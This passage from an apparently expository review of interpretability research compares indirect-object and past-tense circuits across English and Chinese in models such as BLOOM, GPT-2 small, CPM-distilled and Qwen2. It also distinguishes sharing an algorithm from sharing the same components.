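### Indirect objects in English and Chinese

In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared the indirect-object circuit in English and Chinese. They recorded how often each head in the 560-million-parameter BLOOM model made a large contribution in each language. The correlation between the two languages was 0.72. As a control, they compared the English task with an English past-tense task and got a correlation of 0.48. Part of the similarity between languages therefore probably comes from heads that the model uses for many tasks, but the rest seems specific to the indirect-object task. Using path patching, they also found the same kinds of heads doing the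 same jobs in both languages.

They also compared GPT-2 small with CPM-distilled, a Chinese model with the same design and number of parameters. Each model had learned one language, and both had developed nearly the same circuit. The exception was again the negative heads, which in the Chinese model get their information directly from the duplicate token heads and suppress the repeated name.

Zhang and colleagues also studied a task on which English and Chinese differ, using sentences that move from the present to the past. English verbs usually change form, as in "walk" and "walked", while Chinese verbs don't. In a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters, a head that copies the verb was active in both languages, but a head that promotes past-tense forms was frequently active only in English. This agrees with the later results on verb endings in models of up to 9 billion parameters. Zhang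 and colleagues worked only with small models and did not test whether sharing between languages changes with model size.

### The same algorithm or the same components

A claim that language models use the same circuit for indirect objects in English and Chinese could mean several things. Trott's five kinds of correspondence help to distinguish them.

| Correspondence | English and Chinese within BLOOM | GPT-2 small and CPM-distilled |
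| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | same kinds of heads | same kinds, apart from the negative heads |
| Relational | same sequence of steps | nearly the same sequence |
| Positional | largely the same heads | not measured |
| Developmental | not measured | not measured |
| Configurational | same parameters wherever the heads are the same | not measured |

The algorithm described in the first two rows has carried over best between model sizes. Its steps recur in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, although the attention heads that carry them out differ between models.

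Position is a much weaker guide, as Trott found for previous-token heads in Pythia. Among 14-million-parameter models that differed only in their random starting values, these heads formed in either the third or the fourth layer. Previous-token attention grew far more consistently during training, with an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. This growth started slightly earlier in larger models. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the results are evidence about their behaviour but not yet about their function.

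The claim that two languages use the same components is a different one, and it makes sense only within one model, where a single head can serve both languages. The correlation of 0.72 in BLOOM supports this claim at 560 million parameters. Finding the algorithm in a larger model would not support it, because a model could learn the algorithm separately for each language, using different heads. Howe and Wingate's models could likewise contain several copies of one algorithm for their cloned languages.

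The number of languages that fit in a model depends more on whether they share components than on whether they share an algorithm. GPT-2 small and CPM-distilled use nearly the same algorithm but share no parameters, so the similarity saves no space.
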